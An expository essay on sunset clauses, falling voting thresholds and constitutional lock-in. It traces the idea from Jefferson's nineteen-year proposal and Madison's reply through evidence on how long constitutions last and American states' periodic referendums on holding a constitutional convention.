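# Sunset clauses and time-decaying thresholds as remedies for permanent lock-in

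## What lock-in is, and how expiry dates and falling thresholds are meant to prevent it

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date, or after a set event, unless somebody renews it. In 1994, the United States Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years. Some members later tried to make the ban permanent, as Gersen recounts in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), but they failed, and it lapsed without anyone having to vote against it. A falling threshold, or time-decaying threshold, gradually lowers the share of votes needed to change a rule, without setting an end date.

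Lock-in is a state in which a rule, a ruler or a set of values has become very unlikely ever to change. Expiry dates and falling thresholds are possible remedies. Expiring laws are old and common. By the mid-1770s most colonial legislatures in North America had standing committees to report on temporary laws due for renewal, and Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to lapse after nineteen years.

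### Lock-in, deadlock and capture

Writers on the long-term future define lock-in in two ways. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), used the word for situations where key aspects of a civilization's future are almost impossible to change. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) objects that "impossible" depends on whose options one counts, and instead calls a feature of the world locked in once the range of likely long-run outcomes has narrowed sharply. The second definition is more useful for constitutions, because a procedure for change can exist on paper while nobody expects it to work. An amendment to the United States Constitution needs two thirds of each house of Congress and then three quarters of the states, so thirteen of the fifty states can stop it. *The World’s Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* judges that these supermajorities (required shares of votes above one half),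 together with present party politics, make amendment virtually impossible. Any amendment that most Americans want is then in deadlock, meaning that it has majority support but cannot pass because the threshold is too high. It is less clear whether this is also lock-in, since party politics can shift over the long run.

Human regimes have often changed when their leaders aged or died, or when their soldiers and police changed sides. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI able to do any task as well and as cheaply as a person could remove those sources of change, because AI enforcers need not age, could run from backup copies and, if their makers had aligned them well, would not defect. An AI-enforced rule, meaning one that AI systems apply and police with little or no dependence on human officials, might then stay in force even after no one has a reason to keep it.

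Some permanence may be welcome, especially for basic rights. The same paper suggests that a good institution might be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting. A sunset clause is meant to build in such a source of change and make people use it.

A lower threshold would also relieve deadlock. Its danger is capture, in which a narrow group uses the procedure for change to serve itself. The classic account of this trade-off is *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. They take a group of N people and ask how many of them, K, should have to agree before a decision binds everyone. Each member faces two expected costs:

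- External costs are the losses from decisions that others take against the member's interest. They fall as K rises, and reach zero at unanimity.
- Decision costs are the time and bargaining that agreement takes. They rise with K, and rise steeply near unanimity.

The best K for that person and that kind of decision is the one that minimizes the sum of the two. At one extreme, if any single resident of a town can order repairs to their own street and charge them to all the property-tax payers, everyone orders repairs and the town spends far too much on roads. At the other extreme, every voter must agree, so any one of them can demand the whole gain from an agreement in return for their consent. Capture is therefore still possible under a very high threshold, but by the holdouts.

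Buchanan and Tullock's K is the best choice given what people expect when they write the constitution, but it may not be the best forty years later. A fixed threshold also causes a problem that appears only when people make decisions repeatedly. Most laws stay in force until somebody replaces them, so whatever people agree today becomes the starting point for tomorrow's bargaining. Dziuda and Loeper (2010) model this in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*. Two players choose between two policies in each period, their preferences shift with circumstances, and the last policy stands unless both agree to switch. In such a setting, fiscal conservatives might favour more public spending during a recession but still vote against it because they fear their opponents will block a return to lower spending afterwards. Both sides vote partly to protect their future bargaining position,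 so they disagree more often than their real preferences warrant. If they care enough about the future, policy can stop responding to events at all.

With many voters, the problem gets worse as the required supermajority grows, because the voters whose consent is decisive disagree more and also exaggerate their differences more. Under simple majority rule the problem disappears, since the median voter decides every time and has no need to guard against anyone else.

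A sunset clause can break the link without lowering the threshold. If policy reverts to a default chosen in advance, the conservatives can vote for spending this year without weakening their position next year. Dziuda and Loeper prove that this raises the players' combined welfare over a long enough run, under fairly mild conditions on how their preferences vary. However, the proof guarantees the gain for at least one of the two possible defaults, not necessarily both, so a badly chosen default might not produce it. Policy in the model also reverts every period, whereas a real law may run for ten years before anyone has to reconsider it.

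### The four choices in a sunset clause

Drafters of a sunset clause have to decide what expires, what starts and stops the clock, what happens if nobody acts, and what share of votes is needed to renew the rule.

An expiry date can apply to a whole statute, an agency, a single power or only the money. The United States Constitution bars Congress from appropriating funds for the army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit because it would force legislators to deliberate afresh and vote in front of their constituents, and would give the opposition a regular occasion to raise the alarm. Gersen is only partly persuaded. A later Congress could repeal a plainly bad policy anyway, and a temporary bill may be easier to pass in the first place and draw less scrutiny when it comes up for renewal. Japan extended or re-enacted "temporary" laws for its textile industry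 for twenty years. Gersen still favours sunset clauses for newly recognised risks, where legislators know least at the start and will know more by the expiry date. Kysar (2011) doubts that lawmakers can tell which sunset is appropriate, or how broad and how long it should be. That objection is strongest in the cases where Gersen favours sunset clauses, since people who do not yet understand a risk will also struggle to predict when they will.

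A time limit can end on a date, at an event or at some combination of the two. The first American bankruptcy statute, of 1800, was to last five years and then until the end of the next session of Congress, so lawmakers were certain to meet before it expired. They disliked the law and repealed it after three years. Time limits can also pause. Albert's *Temporal Limitations in Constitutional Amendment*, which compares the time limits that constitutions place on their own amendment, describes a Canadian rule that lets the House of Commons proceed without the Senate if the Senate has not approved an amendment within 180 days. The count excludes days when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued, so a government cannot use either to run down the Senate's time.

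Somebody may also move the expiry date, so it matters whether the drafter specifies who can. In 1972 the United States Congress sent the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equality of the sexes, to the states with seven years to ratify it. As the deadline approached, 35 of the necessary 38 states had ratified it, and Congress gave the rest just over three more years. Scholars argued about whether Congress had the power to extend the deadline, and the amendment failed anyway.

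The default on expiry is the rule that applies if the date passes and nobody acts. When the assault weapons ban lapsed, the weapons became legal again under federal law. If army funding lapsed, the army would have no money to pay soldiers. Gersen observes that temporary and permanent laws differ only in their defaults, but that the difference is large because legislating is so difficult. The default also shapes bargaining as the date approaches, since the side that minds it least can more easily hold out.

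Canada's Meech Lake Accord of 1987 illustrates the danger. The accord was a set of constitutional amendments, meant chiefly to satisfy Quebec, that needed the consent of the federal Parliament and all ten provinces within three years. Eight provinces with almost 95 percent of the population approved it. Two did not, so the constitution stayed as it was. Albert suggests that the deadline itself may have caused the brinkmanship, because each missing vote became more valuable as the date approached, and a province could press for concessions and, if it got none, let the time run out. The deadline applied to adopting a change, not to how long a rule lasts, but holdouts can use the same tactic when an expiring rule needs a vote to stay in force.

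### How much support a rule needs to survive

The share of votes required for renewal determines whether a sunset clause helps a rule's supporters or its opponents. Suppose that everyone votes, that repealing a permanent rule requires a share q of the votes, and that a share s of the voters support the rule. The opponents, a share 1 − s, can repeal it if 1 − s is at least q, so the rule survives as long as s is greater than 1 − q. If the rule instead has an end date and renewing it requires a share r of the votes, it survives only if s is at least r.

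| Arrangement | Support the rule needs to survive | Opposition that can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, two thirds to repeal | Just over one third | Two thirds |
| Expires, simple majority to renew | More than half | Half |
| Expires, two thirds to renew | Two thirds | Just over one third |

A permanent rule with 40 percent support stays in force if repeal takes a two-thirds vote, even though most people oppose it. If the rule instead has an end date and needs a majority vote for renewal, it expires on schedule. A rule with 60 percent support survives under either arrangement, but not if renewal takes a two-thirds vote. Just over a third of the voters can then end a rule that most people want, or threaten to end it to extract something else, so high renewal thresholds carry their own risk of capture.

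If r equals 1 − q, the end date makes no difference in these calculations. A rule that one third can renew is about as secure as a permanent rule that only two thirds can repeal. The end date still shifts the burden of acting, because supporters must organise, find time on the agenda and win a vote to keep the rule, whereas opponents of a permanent rule must do this to repeal it.

That burden is heavier where several bodies have to agree. In 1789, members of the First Congress debated whether a law on import duties should have an end date. Some thought the date unnecessary, because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry answered that without one, the president or a single house could block the repeal. Unless Congress has enough votes to override a veto, the president or either house can block both the repeal of a permanent law and the renewal of an expiring one. One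 house had already ended a law by refusing to renew it in colonial Maryland. The assembly there passed a temporary law in 1717 on quitrents, the dues that landholders owed to the colony's proprietor, and kept re-enacting it until the lower house refused in 1733.

### Thresholds that fall

A falling threshold keeps the burden on those who want change and makes it lighter every year. Its simplest form is a straight line down to a floor:

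q(t) = max(q_min, q_0 − kt)

Here q(t) is the share of votes that a change requires t years after the rule took effect, q_0 is the share at the start, k is the yearly drop, and q_min is the floor.

Suppose the threshold starts at 80 percent and falls by one point a year to a floor of 55 percent. A reform with steady support of 65 percent passes only in year 15, when the threshold reaches 65 percent. A reform with 70 percent support would wait ten years and one with 55 percent would wait twenty-five, while one that stayed at 54 percent would never pass. Defenders of the rule can protect it with just over 20 percent of the voters at the start, but they need more than 35 percent by year 15 and more than 45 percent from year 25 onwards.

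The schedule gives lasting support an advantage but doesn't require support to last. A brief surge to 60 percent would fail in year 5 but succeed in year 20. Denmark, Norway and Sweden guard against surges by requiring a general election between the proposal of a constitutional amendment and its final approval, and a drafter could combine this requirement with a falling threshold. The drafter must also say whether the threshold returns to 80 percent after a successful change. If it does, each new rule gets the same early protection as the old one. Otherwise, 55 percent will always be enough to revise any rule adopted after year 25.

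Senator Tom Harkin of Iowa proposed a fast version for the United States Senate, where 60 of the 100 members must agree to end debate before a contested bill can come to a vote. Under his plan, described in the Congressional Record's *Filibuster Rule* (2011), ending debate would take 60 votes at the first attempt, 57 three days later, 54 three days after that, and finally 51. Harkin expected the known schedule to change the bargaining from the first day. A minority that can block a bill forever has no reason to compromise. If it knows that 53 supporters will win at the fourth vote, it can offer only time, and a majority with a crowded calendar will accept some of its amendments to save that time. By the same logic, the 35 percent who oppose the reform in the worked example could demand large concessions in year 1, when their consent would save the reformers fourteen years, but only very small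 ones in year 14.

Harkin first proposed the plan in 1995, when his party held 47 seats, and proposed it again in 2011, when it held 53. The 1995 version received 19 votes.

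## Jefferson's nineteen-year limit on laws and Madison's objections

Jefferson proposed his limit in a letter to James Madison on 6 September 1789. He was the American minister in Paris, where the French Revolution was a few months old. Madison had helped to get the new United States Constitution ratified and now sat in the first Congress. Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. His starting point, that the earth belongs to the living, was already a cliché, according to the historian Herbert Sloan in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (1993), but Jefferson used it to calculate when laws should expire.

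### From usufruct to nineteen years

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson takes it as self-evident that the living hold the earth in usufruct and that the dead have no rights over it. Usufruct is a legal right to use a thing and keep what it yields without owning it. Someone with the usufruct of an orchard, for example, can sell the apples but not the trees.

Jefferson argues that when a man dies, his land goes back to society. His children or creditors receive it only because society's laws give it to them. So nobody has a natural right to pledge his land to pay his debts after he dies. If he did, he might spend the income of several generations in advance, and the land would belong to the dead.

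Jefferson then extends this from one man to a whole generation. He argues that a society's rights are the sum of its members' rights, so a generation cannot pledge the land either. Society can require a dead man's heir to pay his debts, but no higher authority exists to require the same of the next generation. He concludes that generations relate to each other as independent nations do.

To find how long a generation's commitments can last, Jefferson first imagined that everyone is born on the same day and dies on the same day, 34 years after turning 21. He took the 34 years from mortality records, as the average time left to a person of 21. Such a generation could borrow for 34 years at age 21, for 33 at 22, and for only one year at 54.

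Real people are born and die every day, so Jefferson replaces this shrinking allowance with a constant one. A commitment lasts from the day people make it until most of the adults alive that day have died. To calculate this period, he uses a table by the French naturalist Buffon that gives the ages at 23,994 deaths. A society with that many births each year, whose members died at the ages in the table, would always contain 617,703 people, including 348,417 over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounds to 19 years.

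In some printings of the letter, including the one in *The Correspondence of Thomas Jefferson*, laws expire after 34 years rather than 19. The 34 probably comes from the simplified case, in which everyone starts adult life at the same time. It is much longer because it measures the time left to people who have just turned 21, whereas many of the adults alive at any given time are already old. Nineteen is the safer reading, since Madison repeated it in his reply and Jefferson used it again in 1816.

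Jefferson worried most about debt. Suppose, he wrote, that the French under Louis XV had borrowed from Genoa on the promise of no interest for 19 years and 12⅝ percent a year forever after. These terms are roughly equivalent to a 5 percent loan whose unpaid interest compounds for 19 years, since 5 × 1.05^19 is about 12.6. The borrowers could squander the whole sum and leave the entire cost to their successors, who in Jefferson's view would owe nothing. He wanted the constitution that France was then drafting to void any public debt still unpaid after 19 years. This would make lenders more careful and wars harder to finance.

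Jefferson applied the same reasoning to laws. People may govern themselves and their property as they please while they live, he argued, but their authority ends with them. He concluded that every constitution and law expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force, and not of right". He meant the limit to apply to hereditary offices, church lands and perpetual monopolies. He also suggested that Congress grant patents and copyrights for 19 years instead of 14, partly to get people used to the number.

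Jefferson expected Madison to object that later generations can always repeal laws they dislike. He answers first that this objection already grants their right to be free of earlier laws, because it offers repeal as an equivalent to expiry. He then argues that repeal would be equivalent only if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, which is true of no government. The people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, and every proposal meets various checks. Factions take over the public councils, bribery corrupts them, and private interests draw representatives away from the people who elected them. Jefferson concludes that a law with an end date is easier to control than one that somebody must repeal.

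### Madison's three classes of acts

Madison replied on 4 February 1790 (*James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*). He called Jefferson's idea "a great one" but doubted that it could work in every case. He divided a society's acts into constitutions, laws containing commitments that a legislature cannot take back, and ordinary laws.

Madison's objections to the limit for constitutions are practical. He asks whether a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, which helps even the most rational government. He also asks whether regular revision would create harmful factions that might not otherwise exist. Finally, he asks whether a government that had to be actively renewed by a fixed date might miss that date, leaving an interregnum, a period with no lawful government.

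The second class includes public loans, and Madison disputes the theory here too. He says the living may have a natural title to the earth in its natural state, but the dead improved it. Those who enjoy the improvements owe something for them, and can meet that obligation only by carrying out the wishes the dead attached to them. Some debts also benefit people not yet born. A country that borrows to repel a conquest spares many later generations from its effects, and Madison thinks the existing debt of the United States is perhaps mainly for posterity's benefit. Nineteen years might be too short to pay off such debts. His own test is that the burdens passed down should not exceed the benefits.

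Testing whether a debt benefits later generations is better than setting a fixed term, because it separates borrowing for a defensive war from borrowing for royal extravagance. The Genoese loan in Jefferson's example fails this test, and Madison admits that most national debts would too, so the two men agree more about debt than their principles suggest. But somebody would have to apply the test, and the borrowing generation has an obvious interest in finding that its descendants will benefit.

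The third class is ordinary law, on which most property rights depend. If legislators failed to renew those laws in time, the rights would lapse, and Madison foresaw "the most violent struggles" between people who wanted to restore the old distribution of property and people who wanted a new one. Jefferson had argued that the difficulty of passing laws makes repeal a weak protection against oppression, and Madison replied that the same difficulty would make renewal a weak protection against anarchy. Even a small risk of a lapse would lower the value of property, increasingly so as the date approached. People would work less steadily, and the shrewd would profit at the expense of everyone else.

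The danger Madison feared depends on how much law expires at once. Under Jefferson's rule, each law would run for 19 years from its own date, and colonial legislatures had long renewed temporary laws one by one. Madison's fear is more convincing for a country that enacts a whole legal code in one year, or for a new state whose first laws all date from its founding.

### Tacit assent

Madison's alternative was tacit assent, an idea that political writers already accepted. If people do not express dissent from a constitution or a law, others may infer that they agree to it. The law then stays valid without renewal for as long as nobody objects effectively.

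Madison also argues that Jefferson needs the idea of tacit assent. Jefferson assumes that a majority can bind a minority. Madison doubts that this power comes from natural law. He thinks it rests on an agreement people made for convenience, and that they could have agreed to require more than a majority. Before such an agreement exists, only a unanimous decision can bind anyone. If silence can never count as assent, a person who turns 21 the year after the agreement is not bound by majority decisions at all. A vote every 19 years would not solve this problem. Either everyone would have to re-enact every law unanimously each time someone came of age, or each new adult would have to accept majority rule expressly.

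Madison ended by conceding that the principle was useful in some cases. He said he would be delighted to see the United States announce it, as a "salutary curb" on a generation that might impose unjust or unnecessary burdens on its successors, but he had little hope of this. Americans had recently suffered from weak government, he wrote, and were more interested in strengthening it than in limiting its reach into the future.

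### Whether the arguments hold

The mortality calculation is the weakest part of Jefferson's case, because generations overlap. David Hume had already argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that each generation could choose its own government if whole generations replaced one another at once, like silkworms and butterflies, but that people are born and die every hour. Jefferson knew this and tried to deal with it by setting a constant term. In a stable population, people who were already adults at the time of the vote make up only half the electorate after about 19 years.

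Few laws start with everyone's support. Suppose 60 percent of adults back a law, and backers and opponents die at the same even rate. The surviving backers fall below half of the electorate after about six years. With 51 percent support, they fall below half in less than a year. The original backers would remain a majority of living adults for the full 19 years only if every adult had supported the law at the start.

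Jefferson could answer that the whole society makes a law, including the people who voted against it. That would concede that a law can bind people who never agreed to it, and somebody who comes of age a year later is in much the same position as somebody who lost the vote. If the person who lost the vote never had a claim to be free of the law, it is hard to see why the younger person's claim should become decisive in year 19. The 19-year figure also depends on how long people live. If everyone lived to 80 and adults were spread evenly across the ages from 21 upwards, Jefferson's method would give almost 30 years.

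Jefferson's practical argument does not depend on the arithmetic behind the nineteen-year limit. If obstruction and bribery make repeal unreliable, an end date helps whether it comes after ten years or thirty, so the length of the term is a matter of convenience.

Both men argue from the danger of faction, but they have different factions in mind. Jefferson worries about a group that already controls the legislature and protects a law that suits it. An end date forces that group to win a new vote to keep the law. Madison worries about groups that would form because the date was coming, when everything would be open to bargaining. Conner (2025), in *Jefferson and Madison Letters*, connects this objection with Madison's long-standing fear of a short-lived majority that overrides everyone else.

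Jefferson's argument overlooks that a corrupt faction holding the councils would also decide which laws to renew. Expiry hurts the faction when a law grants it a privilege, but helps it when a law limits its power. The faction can let such a limit expire by doing nothing, which is easier than repealing it, and then write the replacement. An end date therefore weakens an entrenched faction only if somebody else has a real say in the renewal vote.

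Madison's argument is weakest where it treats silence as consent. Where a simple majority can repeal a law, its survival suggests that at least half the voters can live with it, although some may lack the time or organisation to act. Where deadlock is likely, as with amendments to the United States Constitution, a provision's survival is much weaker evidence of consent. According to History News Network, members of Congress have proposed almost 12,000 amendments. The country has adopted 27. Probably few of the failed proposals had majority support, but people have still expressed dissent thousands of times, which is hard to describe as silence.

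Hume made a similar objection to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He argued that a man carried onto a ship while asleep does not accept the captain's authority by remaining aboard, since he can leave only by jumping into the sea. Staying shows little consent when leaving is too difficult or dangerous, and leaving a law in place likewise shows little consent when the law is nearly impossible to repeal.

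Madison recognized part of the problem. He called the operation of tacit assent "dangerous" but said that wise plans of government could remedy this danger more easily than the effects of mass expiry. One such remedy would be to make repeal easier. Lowering the threshold for repeal as a rule ages would make silence better evidence of consent. If repeal needs 80 percent of the votes and nobody attempts it, opposition to the rule may still be as high as 79 percent. Once the threshold has dropped to 55 percent, the same inaction suggests that opposition is below 55 percent, provided that opponents would have acted if they could win.

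### Jefferson's second version, and the French one

Jefferson returned to the subject in 1816, when Samuel Kercheval asked him to support a convention to rewrite Virginia's constitution. Reformers wanted a more democratic government and more legislative seats for the western part of the state. The legislature resisted a convention until 1829, which fits Jefferson's claim that people who hold power under a set of rules can stop others from changing them.

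In *Letter to Samuel Kercheval*, Jefferson mocks people who treat constitutions as too sacred to touch, but he is more cautious than he was in 1789. He opposes frequent and untried changes and thinks people should put up with moderate imperfections. He now argues more from learning. As discoveries are made and opinions change, a society that keeps its ancestors' institutions is like a man still wearing the coat that fitted him as a boy. He also warns that monarchs in Europe had clung to old abuses and left their subjects to seek change through violence.

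Jefferson's 1789 proposal would also have made a constitution expire after nineteen years, whereas in 1816 he asked only for "a solemn opportunity" to revise it every nineteen or twenty years, so that each generation could hand it on "with periodical repairs". If nobody revises it, the old constitution presumably stays in force, which largely answers Madison's objections about an interregnum and property. This puts less pressure on a rule's defenders than an end date does, though a guaranteed convention of elected delegates would let the people bypass a hostile legislature. American states that must ask voters whether to rewrite the constitution have adopted a version of this.

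The declaration of rights attached to the French constitution of 1793 stated the same principle, that a people always has the right to revise its constitution and that one generation cannot subject future generations to its laws. It set no time limit, and the constitution never took effect. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) point out in *Introduction* that the French constitution of 1791 lasted little more than a year and that fourteen more followed it. France thus got the constitutional turnover that Jefferson wanted, but through upheaval rather than on a schedule.

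French lawyers now use the phrase "future generations" differently than in the eighteenth century, when, as the jurist Rochfeld notes, the concern was that present laws should not limit later people's freedom to make their own. According to a report by the French legal research institute IERDJ (2023), the phrase has come to imply duties towards the people of the future, because of fears since the Second World War about the power of technology. This adds an argument against uniform expiry. Jefferson's premise was that the living hold the earth in usufruct, and someone who holds it that way must leave it usable. A rule that protects a forest or limits a poison may have to bind several generations to leave the last of them any choice, so his premise can support some long-lasting rules. Madison's test of benefits against burdens handles these cases better than a 19-year limit does.

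### How long constitutions last

*The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a 2009 book by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, reports that only half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years, the limit Jefferson proposed more than two centuries earlier. Its conclusion calls his proposal "uncannily prescient". The match is a coincidence, because Jefferson used human lifespans to calculate how long a constitution could rightfully bind people, whereas real constitutions often end in coups and other crises.

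Nineteen years is also a prediction from a statistical model, as the legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones stressed in 2025. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton described the method in an earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), which counted 792 constitutions in independent states between 1789 and 2006. They measured each constitution's lifespan from the date it came into force until a government formally suspended it or replaced it without following its amendment procedure. By 2006, governments had replaced 518 and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. A simple average would treat those 192 as if they had ended in 2006, so the researchers used a survival model, which allows for constitutions that are still in force. The results have changed between versions, and the researchers' 2006 draft had a lower mean and a median of only eight years.

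| Source | Constitutions covered | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Elkins and colleagues, 2006 draft | 736 worldwide | Mean 14.9 years, median 8 |
| Elkins and colleagues, 2007 paper | 792 worldwide | Mean 17 years, half dead by age 18 |
| Elkins and colleagues, 2009 book | Worldwide since 1789 | Half live more than 19 years |
| Jones, 2025 | 95 in Western Europe, the United States and Canada | Observed mean 43 years |
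| Jones, 2025 | 289 in Latin America and the Caribbean | Observed mean 15 years |

The worldwide figures do not show these regional differences. Haiti and the Dominican Republic alone account for about 7 percent of all constitutions, and Nardi (2009), in *Book Review*, suspects that the average lifespan would be somewhat longer without them. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 between 1844 and 2006, under governments that the 2007 paper describes as consistently authoritarian. Frequent replacement there did not give each generation a chance to govern itself.

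Rulers often replace constitutions to escape the limits those constitutions impose. In 1937 President Getúlio Vargas of Brazil voided a three-year-old constitution that would have barred his re-election. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela could not get amendments past their legislatures, so they oversaw new constitutions that extended the presidential term. A fixed end date would have given such rulers a lawful occasion to do the same, which supports Madison's argument about faction.

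Elkins and colleagues also offer a modern version of Madison's point about reverence. A constitution has no outside enforcer, so it restrains a president only if many people resist a violation together, and they must first agree on what counts as a violation. That agreement takes time to form. In their data, the risk of replacement peaks at around age ten and again at around thirty-five, and constitutions do not start to become secure until almost fifty. A 19-year limit would end every constitution long before then. Selection may explain part of this pattern, since constitutions that reach fifty were probably sturdier from the beginning.

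The 2007 paper concludes that stable democracies have generally not coped with frequent constitutional turnover, with France one of the few exceptions. It warns that this is a correlation, because the crises that end constitutions also end democracies. The 2009 book is less critical and finds suggestive evidence of "some real benefits" from periodic replacement. Most of these replacements were unscheduled, often following a coup or a change of regime, so they are a poor guide to what happens when everyone knows the date in advance.

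The evidence better supports Jefferson's position of 1816. According to the 2007 model, a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70 percent chance of reaching age fifty, against 13 percent for one that is hard to amend. Ginsburg and Melton credit the same flexibility for the survival of Norway's 1814 constitution (The Local, *Norway's constitution beats US rival*, 2014). Jefferson's warning about monarchs who refused gradual change rests on the same idea, that people who cannot repair a constitution will eventually discard it. However, the model may exaggerate the effect, because the researchers count a constitution as surviving any change that follows its amendment procedure, however sweeping. South Korea's constitution, for example, counts as having survived several overhauls by amendment.

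## American states that must ask voters whether to rewrite the constitution

Fourteen American states must ask voters at fixed intervals whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution, a version of what Jefferson proposed in 1816. concon.info's *Periodic Constitutional Convention Comparative Information* lists five states that ask every ten years (Alaska, Hawaii, Iowa, New Hampshire and Rhode Island), one that asks every sixteen (Michigan) and eight that ask every twenty (Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Missouri, Montana, New York, Ohio and Oklahoma).

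According to the Iowa State Constitutional Convention Clearinghouse, voters usually decide first whether to hold a convention, then elect delegates, and finally vote on whatever the delegates propose, so a yes vote on the first question does not itself change the constitution. If Michigan's voters had approved a convention in November 2026, they would have elected 148 delegates, according to Michigan News Source. The delegates would have met in Lansing in October 2027. Because voters refused, the question will next appear in 2042, as the Citizens Research Council's *Michigan Constitutional Issues* (2026) explains.

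The old constitution stays in force if voters reject the convention or its proposals. Michigan's voters rejected two drafted constitutions, in 1867 and 1873. The requirement schedules a vote but is not a sunset clause, because the constitution continues without being renewed. In principle, it does stop a legislature from keeping the question off the ballot.

Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Kentucky were the first states to require a vote on whether to rewrite the constitution, in the late 1700s, and New York followed in 1846. Benjamin gives three reasons for the requirement in *The mandatory constitutional convention question referendum*. The first is that people should be able to change their government without relying on officeholders who benefit from its flaws. The second, which Jefferson argued, is that each generation should be able to choose its own arrangements. The third came from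 more conservative supporters, who thought a regular vote would calm agitation by showing how much backing reform really had. They expected voters to confirm the existing constitution more often than not, and voters have done so.

### The record

Benjamin cites Robert Martineau's count of all the automatic votes held up to 1969. Of the 72 votes, 20 (28 percent) led to conventions. Eleven of those 20 were in New Hampshire, where for most of that time a convention was the only way to amend the constitution. A yes vote there might have meant only that people wanted an amendment, so the early success rate overstates support for full revision.

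Over the next three decades, 25 automatic votes produced four conventions (16 percent), two in New Hampshire and one each in Hawaii and Rhode Island. With so few votes, the drop from 28 percent could be chance. The failures since 1984 are much harder to attribute to chance. Rhode Island's approval that year, by 159,801 votes to 137,096, was the last that led to a convention. concon.info's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present* lists 36 later votes up to 2022, and Rhode Island and Michigan have each held one since. None of these 38 votes produced a convention, while about ten or eleven would have at the pre-1970 rate.

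Most of these votes were not close. *Conventional Wisdom?* (Lewis, Collens and Cutler, 2019) puts average support since 2002 at 36 percent. Support was between 29 and 34 percent in Iowa in 2020 and in Alaska, Missouri and New Hampshire in 2022. Rhode Island's official results page, *2024 General Election* (2024), gives 37.6 percent in favour.

Michigan voters rejected a constitutional convention on 3 November 2026. The Associated Press called the result that evening with 75.5 percent against (Dailey 2026, *‘Money Out of Politics’ ballot measure passes, constitutional convention fails*). Officials had counted only 15 percent of the votes, so the certified share may differ. The state certified the election on 23 November, with a record midterm turnout of more than 4.8 million (Michigan Secretary of State 2026, *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifies record-breaking 2026 General Election*).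 Support for a convention in Michigan had risen from 23 percent in 1978 to 28 percent in 1994 and 33 percent in 2010, but the early count suggests that it fell back to about its 1978 level.

### Majorities that got no convention

In at least four votes, more people voted for a convention than against it, but no convention followed. The figures come from concon.info and the Iowa clearinghouse.

| Vote | Yes | No | Why no convention met |
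|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa, 1920 | 279,652 | 221,763 | The legislature passed no law to set it up |
| Alaska, 1970 | 34,911 | 34,472 | A lawsuit challenged how the state ran the vote, and a second vote in 1972 failed |
| Hawaii, 1996 | 163,869 | 160,153 | Blank ballots counted against it |
| Maryland, 2010 | 897,239 | 751,228 | The legislature held that it needed a majority of everyone who voted in the election |

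Iowa's two legislative chambers said they could not agree on the terms for a convention. A concon.info page dates the episode to 1922, but Ballotpedia's *Iowa Constitutional Convention, Question 1 (1920)*, which takes its count from the state's Official Register, confirms that the vote was on 2 November 1920. Rural groups had led the campaign for a convention, and new laws in 1921 may have given them enough of what they wanted. Iowa had also come close to a convention in 1900. For three weeks that November, the county results showed a narrow yes, but the state canvassing board then found another 1,000 no votes, and the convention lost by 555.

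In Hawaii, litigants argued that the required majority meant a majority of everyone who voted in the election, including people who left this question blank, and the courts agreed. A convention therefore needs more yes votes than no votes and blanks combined. Yes votes outnumbered no votes by 3,716, so 3,716 blank ballots were enough to defeat it.

Hawaii includes blank ballots in the total, so a convention needs more than a simple majority of the voters who answer the question, and how much more depends on how many skip it. If a share b of voters skip the question, a convention needs more than 1/(2(1 − b)) of those who answer. With 20 percent blank, that is 62.5 percent. In New York in 1997, 1,693,788 of about 4.2 million voters skipped the convention question. Under Hawaii's rule, a convention there would have needed about 84 percent of the people who answered.

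Michigan had a similar rule until 1960, according to Ballotpedia's *Michigan Constitutional Convention Question (1926)*. That year, voters revised the procedure through a citizens' initiative, a measure placed on the ballot by petition. They approved a convention in 1961 and adopted its constitution in 1963. According to concon.info, the 1960 revision prepared the way, so a lower threshold may have ended a deadlock.

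### Oklahoma's missing question

Oklahoma's legislature has avoided the problem of a yes vote by not putting the question to voters. The state constitution provides that the question "shall be submitted to the people at least once in every twenty years", but the article does not specify who must submit it or what happens if nobody does (Oklahoma Senate, 2022). Oklahomans voted no in 1926, 1950 and 1970, each time by more than two to one, according to concon.info's *Oklahoma Constitutional Conventions*. The next vote was due in 1990, but the bill to hold it died in the legislature.

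In 1994 legislators asked voters to repeal the requirement. Voters kept it, but legislators still left the convention question off the ballot. Only 24 percent had wanted a convention in 1970, so many of the people who voted to keep the requirement probably didn't want a convention but still wanted to be asked.

In 2026, Oklahoma's House speaker, Kyle Hilbert, sponsored a bill that would finally have put the question to voters. KGOU, a public radio station, reported that some lawmakers worried about who would have a say in the convention. Their worry was reasonable, because *Oklahoma Civics Class -- Part 4b* (GenXpletives, 2026), a newsletter article, says the bill would have made sitting legislators all 149 of the delegates. Voters would still have had to approve the result, but a convention made up of legislators gives them little opportunity to bypass the legislature.

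The bill failed. According to Ballotpedia, Oklahoma Governor Kevin Stitt issued an order on 25 August setting a vote for 6 April 2027, which led to a dispute with the attorney general over who may put the question on the ballot when the legislature does not. A former state lawmaker then sued the governor (Ramos 2026, *Former state lawmaker sues Stitt over call for Oklahoma constitutional convention state*).

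A careful drafter could prevent most of these failures by naming the official who must put the question on the ballot, fixing the date of the convention and the method of choosing delegates, and stating whether blank ballots count. The drafter would also need to let a court or another official act if that official does not. Otherwise, a legislature can defeat the procedure by doing nothing. Benjamin notes that legislators can also obstruct it more subtly, by declining to fund any preparation for a convention and then arguing that holding one unprepared would be too risky.

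### Why voters say no

Obstruction explains only a few of the failures. In 36 of the 38 votes since 1984, more people voted against a convention than for it.

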